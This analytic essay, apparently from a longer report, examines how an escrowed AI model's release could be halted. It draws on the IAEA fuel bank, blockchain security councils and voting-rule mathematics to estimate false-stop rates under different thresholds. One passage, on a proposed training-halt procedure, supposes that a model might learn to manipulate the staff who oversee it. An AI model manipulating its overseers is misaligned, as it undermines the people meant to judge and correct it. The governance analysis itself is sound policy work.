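A state that doesn't trust foreign suppliers to fuel its nuclear power stations can build its own enrichment plant, which can also make material for bombs. Guaranteed fuel supplies are meant to remove that reason for building one, so the bargain resembles an escrow.

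India's experience shows why states doubted the promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for the reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that allowed fuel exports only to states that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities, which India did not. The law applied to existing contracts after a short grace period. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator refused two shipments, President Carter overruled it, the House of Representatives voted to block them, and the Senate let them through by 48 to 46. Further shipments stayed in doubt until France took over as supplier in 1982. The test had shocked Congress and given it a serious reason to act, but the United States had changed the release condition fifteen years after signing, without needing a neutral body to agree.

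The IAEA's fuel bank is an attempt to do better. The agency's board approved it in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. Several developing states worried that it would become a pretext for denying them their own enrichment. Donors gave about $150 million for the bank, which is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. Since the end of 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough for roughly one full load of a large reactor.

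A state can ask for the uranium if it meets conditions that the board fixed in advance:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted its supply for a power station, and it can't buy fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
- It has an agreement in force that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA inspection.
- The agency has concluded that none of its declared material has gone missing, and the board is not considering any question about its compliance.

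The IAEA's director general decides whether a request for uranium from the agency's fuel bank meets the criteria for release, without another vote of the board. The requesting state pays the market price in advance so the agency can refill the bank. The state may use the uranium only to make fuel for its power station and may not enrich it further.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is the closest existing thing to a neutral custodian applying fixed conditions. Inspectors decide every year whether each state's material is accounted for, so the most important finding is usually made before anyone asks for fuel. The weak point is the condition that a state must not be under a board inquiry into its compliance. A majority of the board could in effect stop a delivery by opening an inquiry, while appearing only to investigate. Kazakhstan's location could also stop a delivery, because the country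 is landlocked and the IAEA needed transit arrangements with Russia and China to ship the uranium out.

National guarantees leave more discretion with the supplier:

| Guarantee | What it consists of | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA owns | The director general, under fixed conditions |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | About 120 tonnes in Russia, set aside in 2010 | The director general, who makes the request; Russia has promised to grant the export permits |
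| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes from dismantled weapons material | The US government, under its own export law |
| British assurance | No stock, but a promise not to block commercial enrichment contracts for political reasons | The British government, under an agreement that the IAEA co-signs |

Under the American scheme, the United States, which let India down, would again make the decision. The Russian scheme adds an outside judge, but the uranium is in Russia, so the government could break its promise and keep it. The British promise addresses the override itself, because the government gives up a power to interfere and leaves the goods with ordinary companies.

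No state has publicly drawn on the IAEA uranium bank. The guarantee may be working, because a supplier gains little by cutting off a customer that has an alternative. It is equally possible that the market has been reliable, that utilities hold enough fuel to outlast most disputes, or that the bank doesn't hold what reactor operators need. Reactors need finished fuel assemblies, and the bank holds only the uranium for making them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, operators of Soviet-designed reactors looked for another company to make their assemblies, and the bank could not have helped them with that.

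There is no evidence on f, because the director general has had no requests to judge and so no chance to wrongly refuse a safe one. States' behaviour suggests that they place only limited trust in an untested guarantee. The United Arab Emirates, which gave money for the bank, has renounced enrichment, but Brazil, which abstained in the vote, continues to enrich its own uranium.

### Blockchain security councils

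Networks such as Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet and ZKsync Era process transactions on their own computers and record the results on Ethereum, where contracts hold the users' money. A mistake in those contracts could let a thief empty them, and the normal procedure for changing them takes weeks. Each network therefore has a security council, a group of people and firms who can change the software at once if enough of them sign. In 2025 the rules were roughly these:

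| Network | Who has to agree to an immediate change | Other powers |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | 9 of 12 council members, elected by holders of the network's token | None alone, and the council has to publish its reasons afterwards |
| OP Mainnet | 10 of 13 council members, and 5 of 7 signers from the Optimism Foundation | A guardian can pause withdrawals |
| ZKsync Era | 9 of 12 council members, 5 of 8 guardians, and the network's foundation | 3 council members can freeze the network for 12 hours, and 9 can freeze it for seven days |

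ZKsync's freezes are working examples of a hold. A small number of council members can start a short freeze, while a longer one takes more signatures. Both expire automatically, and the council can't repeat a freeze until the network has gone through an upgrade.

L2BEAT, a group that monitors these networks, rates them in stages according to how far users still have to trust people. For the middle stage, a council needs at least eight members and a threshold of at least 75 percent, with enough outsiders to block a decision. For the highest stage, the council may act immediately only on a fault that a contract on Ethereum can verify. The usual example is a network whose two independent proof systems have approved contradictory results. Before any other change, users must have at least 30 days to withdraw their money. By the end of 2025, Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet had reached the middle stage,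 and their councils still had wider powers than the highest stage allows.

In June 2024 OP Mainnet began letting anyone, not only approved parties, challenge a false claim about the network's results. Two months later outside reviewers found serious flaws in the new system, which nobody had exploited. The Optimism Foundation used the guardian's power to return the network to approved parties only, and developers repaired the flaws and reopened the system in September. The developers published the flaws, so anyone who understood the code could confirm that the stop was justified. But nobody could have proved the flaws to a contract on Ethereum in advance, and under the strictest rule the guardian would have had to let users withdraw for 30 days while the flaws stayed open to attack.

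In April 2026 thieves stole roughly $290 million from KelpDAO, a service that issues tokens backed by ether, and some of the money reached the Arbitrum One network. Arbitrum's council moved about 30,000 ether, then worth some $70 million, out of the thieves' reach and left Arbitrum's token holders to decide what to do with it. Most people would call this a good use of the power, but Arbitrum's own software had no fault, so the council went beyond repairing the network. Courts and governments can now see that the council is able to take anyone's money in the same way.

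The L2BEAT rule nearly eliminates false stops by letting the council act immediately only on contradictions that a machine can check. An escrow could adopt it for a few faults, such as a deposited file that doesn't match the one the reviewers tested. It couldn't use the rule for the danger that worries people most, because two sets of tests can give conflicting results on whether a model helps a beginner make a pathogen, and no contract can determine which is right. Applied to AI, the rule would therefore lower f but also eliminate most of d, the share of dangers caught.

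### What cases like these can show about f

These episodes show that false stops happen, and that a single holder without a reviewer can impose one within a day of hearing about a possible danger. They don't show how often false stops happen, because that depends on how many safe releases the holder could have stopped. For the fuel bank that number is zero. For the Commerce Department it might include every leading American model of recent years, or only the very few at the level of Mythos. Someone who counted ten comparable releases and judged that one was falsely stopped would estimate f at 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Every beneficiary in the earlier example would accept a rate at the low end of that interval, but only the least committed would accept one at the high end.

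The choice of cases makes the estimate less reliable. The Fable 5 cut-off is famous because a large company and several governments protested. A justified stop that a company accepted quietly would have made no headlines, and neither would the many launches that officials considered stopping but allowed. Cases from the news therefore exaggerate f. However, a company may also delay a safe model because it fears an order to stop. Such a delay is close to a false stop, but nobody records it, which makes f look too low. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

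It is also hard to tell which stops were false. If a holder refuses a release for good, nobody sees what the model would have done. A temporary stop is more informative because people can see what happens after the release. But if a company changed what it was releasing in the meantime, as Anthropic changed its classifier, the absence of disaster is weak evidence about the original. Outcomes can't settle disputes about entitlement, such as the one over Iran.

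Even a well-measured rate would apply only to one holder under one set of rules. The Commerce Department had no deadline, no reviewer and nothing to pay, whereas Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures and has to explain itself in public. Applying either one's rate to the five reviewers suggested for the running example would be guesswork, and an escrow couldn't easily measure its own. To show with 95 percent confidence that f is below 0.11, the most that a beneficiary giving up 80 would accept, reviewers would have to let 26 safe releases in a row go ahead, but the escrow in the example has only one release, on 1 January 2032.

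## Who may stop a release, and how many must agree

The parties to an escrow have to predict the rate of false stops from what they know about the holders. They also have to decide how many holders must agree to stop a release, which greatly affects that rate even if every holder is honest.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge of the model | Interest in a stop | Speed | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
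| Depositor alone | The most | Keeps its lead | Minutes | Its own government |
| Beneficiaries | Little, unless they can test the deposit | None, unless the model threatens them | Days, if they must agree among themselves | Their own citizens |
| Joint council | What each side shows it | Members pull in both directions | Days | The governments that appoint its members |
| Technical body | A great deal, if it can test the deposit | Little, though a disaster would hurt its reputation more than a delay | Hours to weeks | Whoever appoints and pays it |
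| Court | What the parties file | None | Often years for a judgment | Nobody directly, but it publishes its reasons |

A depositor without a vote can still use its knowledge to raise an alarm and leave the decision to others. Hastings-Woodhouse separates these roles in her plan for an American AI project. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by asking one designated colleague, who would avoid contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and a board of experts would make the final decision. She admits that a saboteur could misuse this power, and offers a slower version in which staff request a pause and reviewers answer quickly. In an escrow, the staff would work for the depositor, which gains from delay, so a hold they started should last a few days at most.

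The beneficiaries are a less obvious choice, but the promise was made to them, so they can waive it. If a stop needed the consent of most of them, no depositor could use the emergency power as a pretext for breaking its promise. But they would rarely consent. A state that wants the model to catch up with a military rival will discount that rival's warnings about it. The beneficiaries may also be willing to accept a danger that would fall mostly on countries outside the agreement.

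A technical body could judge the evidence better than either side, provided that its decisions are binding. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which compares nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics boards and export controls, concludes that recommendations and voluntary frameworks consistently fail to restrain motivated actors. The American board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons plants issues recommendations that the Department of Energy must answer but may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with binding authority, appointed under the same rules as the nuclear board. The president would nominate up to five experts, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could come from one party.

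Deciding who counts as an expert is harder. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they saw the risks. Whoever chooses the experts therefore partly determines how often releases are stopped. She would limit the board to technical safety, though she concedes that fear of a competitor could still influence its judgement. An escrow could narrow the task further by having the body estimate only the chance of danger. In 2027, the parties would set how high that chance must be to stop the release.

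A court has no stake in the outcome, but judges can't test an AI model. The commentary in *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, shows how slow ordinary procedure is compared with AI. The draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. The drafters cut this to five and thought even that might be too long. The Convention also encourages states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but its governing bodies need authorisation from the UN General Assembly before they can ask the court for an opinion. A court would be better at deciding afterwards whether a depositor had followed the procedure and what it owed if it had not.

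### One objector out of nine

A joint council could include members from both sides and some technical experts. Its behaviour would then depend on how many members have to agree, for a reason that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, set out. They imagine N people who can each take some action alone, and who all want only the common good. The action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each person estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that at least one of them acts is

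P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If any one of four people can take an action worth −1, and their estimates of its value have normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, the action has about an even chance of going ahead. This happens even when nobody is biased or selfish, because the person who most overestimates the action's value decides for everybody. A larger group is likely to contain a larger overestimate.

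The same problem arises in reverse when any one member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, and one giantess refuses. If nine people could each block a release worth +1, at least one would wrongly block it about 79 percent of the time.

An escrow's holders have to deal with both safe and dangerous models. Take nine holders who judge independently. Each votes to stop a dangerous release with a chance of 0.7 and a safe one with a chance of 0.1. The next table gives the results for different voting rules, using the earlier model with p = 0.1 and B = 100:

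| Votes needed to stop | False stops f | Dangers caught d | Value at L = 500 | Value at L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 0 | 0 | 40 | −110 |
| 1 | 0.61 | Nearly 1 | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.05 | Nearly 1 | 85 | 84 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.97 | 88 | 84 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 85 | 70 |
| 7 | Nearly 0 | 0.46 | 63 | −17 |
| 9 | Nearly 0 | 0.04 | 42 | −102 |

A single holder with the same judgement would be worth 66 at L = 500, so letting eight more people each stop a release alone makes the result much worse. At f = 0.61, even the beneficiary that gives up only 40 by joining would refuse to sign. Requiring unanimity protects the beneficiaries almost perfectly but stops almost none of the releases that should be stopped.

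The best number of objections to require depends on how much harm is possible. If four of the nine holders object, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 52 percent. If three object, it is about 5 percent, and if only one objects, it is about 1 in 8,000. The threshold for refusal calculated earlier was about 17 percent at L = 500, so four objections are enough there. At L = 2,000 it was just under 5 percent, so three are barely enough.

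That last figure assumes that the lone objector has no better evidence than the others. Bostrom and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own argument, because many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They answer that people may remember the successes better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, emphasizes their concession. In an escrow, a short hold gives a lone objector with special evidence the time needed to show it to the others.

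Holders can also correct for the curse themselves. A holder who can block a release alone should ask what it would mean if all the others disagreed, and demand stronger evidence before acting. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the curse doesn't apply to every group of agents, although people often assume it does. If the errors are normally distributed, nine holders who demanded stronger evidence could each cut their false alarms from 10 percent to 1 percent while still recognising 30 percent of dangers. With one vote enough to stop a release, the chance of a false stop, f, would then be about 0.09, the chance of stopping a real danger, d, about 0.96, and the value at L = 500 about 80. But this depends on every holder being honest, since one that wanted delay would have no reason to raise its standard.

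### Holders who want delay

If three of the nine holders gain from delay and always vote to stop, the five-vote rule requires only two more votes, and f rises from 0.001 to about 0.11. That is slightly more than a beneficiary giving up 80 would accept, so the states whose restraint matters most might stay out. With four such holders f is 0.41, and with five it is 1, so the beneficiaries never get the model.

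Raising the threshold helps if the parties know how many holders will always vote to stop. With three such holders, a six-vote rule gives f = 0.016 and d = 0.93, and the value at L = 500 returns to 85. But if all nine holders are honest, the same rule catches only 73 percent of dangers and the value falls to 76. The parties could instead balance the council with three holders who always vote to stop and three who always vote to release, so that the other three decide by majority. Then f is 0.03, which any beneficiary in the example would accept, but d falls to 0.78.

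Bostrom and colleagues also ask who should have a vote. They consider giving one to everyone the decision affects. In an escrow, that would include countries outside the agreement that a pathogen could reach. They also consider excluding anyone who would ignore the result. A depositor that has promised computing capacity but still has the chips in its own warehouse could vote to stop the release and, if it lost, refuse to ship them, even though the other members had bound themselves to the result.

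### When everyone reads the same report

The table assumes that the holders make mistakes independently, but they would probably all read the same test results. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) lists shared information, deliberation and strategic voting as reasons why votes are correlated, and notes that adding voters then helps little.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine AI models from seven developers' families. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. Kohli compared which items each model got wrong and computed the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

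n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine AI judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent expected from independent judges with the same error rates. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. Human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of items that Kohli tried. Escrow reviewers who relied on AI models to run or interpret their tests could end up closer to 2.2.

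*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes a model that Ladha published in 1993, in which votes depend on a common source and are otherwise independent. Suppose the nine holders' common source is a report that warns of danger for 13 in 16 dangerous models and 1 in 16 safe ones. Each holder votes to stop with probability 0.85 if the report warns of danger and 0.05 if it doesn't. Each holder still votes to stop 0.7 of dangerous models and 0.1 of safe ones, but the nine votes are now worth only about two independent votes.

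Under the five-vote rule, f rises to 0.06, d falls to 0.81, and the value at L = 500 drops from 85 to 75. Any threshold from three votes to six gives nearly the same result, because the holders' votes largely follow the same report. A hundred holders would do no better, because they would all share the same mistake. If three separate teams tested the model and each wrote a report for three of the holders, the value would recover to about 81. Parties with money to spend on better decisions should therefore fund more independent testing before adding council seats.

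### A rule for opening is a rule for blocking

The number of key-holders needed to open a deposit also determines how many can block it, as with the drand network. Under Forethought's proposal, any four of the nine founding states could keep the model locked. According to the table, this is the best rule at L = 500, with a value of 88. But the table includes only deliberate objections. If each holder were also absent or undecided one time in ten, f would rise from 0.008 to about 0.07.

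In the proposed project, votes and keys follow different rules. A release needs a two-thirds majority, so the United States could block one with its 52 percent of the votes. The other eight founders would have 15 percent between them, yet any six of them would have enough parts of the key to decrypt the model without the United States, in breach of the voting rule. Four of them could keep the model locked with about 7.5 percent of the votes, if the eight divided their share equally.

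The nine founders together would have 67 percent of the votes, a third of a point more than the two-thirds they need, so one dissenter could leave them short unless other members supported them. Companies could buy equity but would get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent on offer, and the count excluded their shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The main proposal would still require the agreement of five other founders, but the draft treaty text appended to it mentions only the share of votes.

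Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing unanimous approval in their scheme for chip rules with a weighted vote among states, and even large companies might bargain for a vote. They expect major states to reject this unless each has enough votes to block a decision alone. Otherwise the others could combine to slow down a type of chip that mostly one state uses, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. If a decision needs k of n votes, they say a state needs n − k votes to block it. It needs n − k + 1, because with n − k it would leave the others the k votes they need.

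They see some advantages in letting a supermajority overrule a single state, since this could prevent one state from gaining too much power. States might agree to it if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. The authors also consider openly accepting the veto, on the grounds that AI development that affects everyone should need the consent of all major stakeholders.

But a veto that protects states from new restrictions also lets each of them stop a release, as in the earlier example of chips with rising limits. Aarne and Petrie describe a licence that is valid if any one of several major states signs it, so a chip is disabled only if all of them refuse. If nine states used that rule in an escrow, the beneficiaries would be almost certain of the release, but the states would stop only 4 percent of dangerous releases.

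### A council without vetoes

Article III of the draft treaty on superintelligence would create a council of 15 members with one vote each. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto, and ten other states would serve two-year terms. Most decisions would need a majority, but appointing or recalling the director-general would need two-thirds. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would begin with only the United States and China, so that few parties would have to agree to change the rules. A majority of two members is both of them, so either could block any decision.

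The director-general could tighten limits on training at once if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Council members would first seek consensus, then vote if they had not reached it after 24 hours. An escrow could use a similar rule, under which one person could start a hold but only a majority could extend it.

The attendance rules would matter as much as the majority required. Ten members must be present for a vote, so if six stayed away, the council could not approve anything and the director-general's change would lapse. Six governments could therefore end a hold without explaining why, although defeating one takes eight votes when everyone attends. An escrow could avoid this by setting no minimum attendance, though a very small number of members might then make the decision.

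If only one official can start a hold, some dangerous releases will also be missed. With the earlier rates, a majority of 15 independent members would catch 95 percent of dangerous releases, and the arrangement would be worth about 87 at L = 500. If the director-general, with the same 0.7 chance of noticing a danger as each member, had to notice it first, the arrangement would catch only about 67 percent, and its value would fall to 73.

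A better rule would let any one of the nine holders in the example start a seven-day hold, and require five votes to continue it. At least one holder would start a needless hold on 61 percent of safe models, but a week's delay reduces a beneficiary's gain by only about 0.3, so the average loss is about 0.2. If the week's testing raised each holder's chance of recognising a danger from 0.7 to 0.8, the five-vote rule would stop 98 percent of dangerous models, and the value would be about 89. Repeated holds would lengthen the delay and undo this advantage, so each holder should be able to start only one.

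The parties also have to protect the voting rule. Under *Article XIV* of the draft treaty, a majority of the council could change technical definitions, but changing the voting procedure would need an amendment that no party opposed. One state could therefore block any change to the procedure, although no state could veto a decision made under it. Beneficiaries would want the same protection, because otherwise a majority could lower the number of votes needed for a stop in 2031, after the beneficiaries had held back for four years.

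### Who picks the last reviewer

In the earlier day-by-day example, each side named two reviewers, and those four chose a fifth. Continuing a hold took three votes, and renewing it on day 90 took four. If all five reviewers were honest and independent, the three-vote rule would give f = 0.009 and d = 0.84, for a value of about 81 at L = 500. But if each side's nominees always voted for their side, the fifth reviewer would decide alone after the first week, and the value would fall to 66. The renewal on day 90 would always fail, because the beneficiaries' two nominees would vote against it whatever the tests had found, leaving at most three of the four votes needed.

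A panel of nine, with two nominees from each side and five independent members whom neither side controls, would solve most of this. If the nominees voted with their sides, requiring five votes to stop a release would mean that three of the independent members had to agree, which restores the value of 81. Renewing a stop should take no more than five votes, since requiring a sixth would cut the share of dangers caught to about 53 percent. The parties should choose the independent members and their substitutes in 2027, before either side knows the test results.
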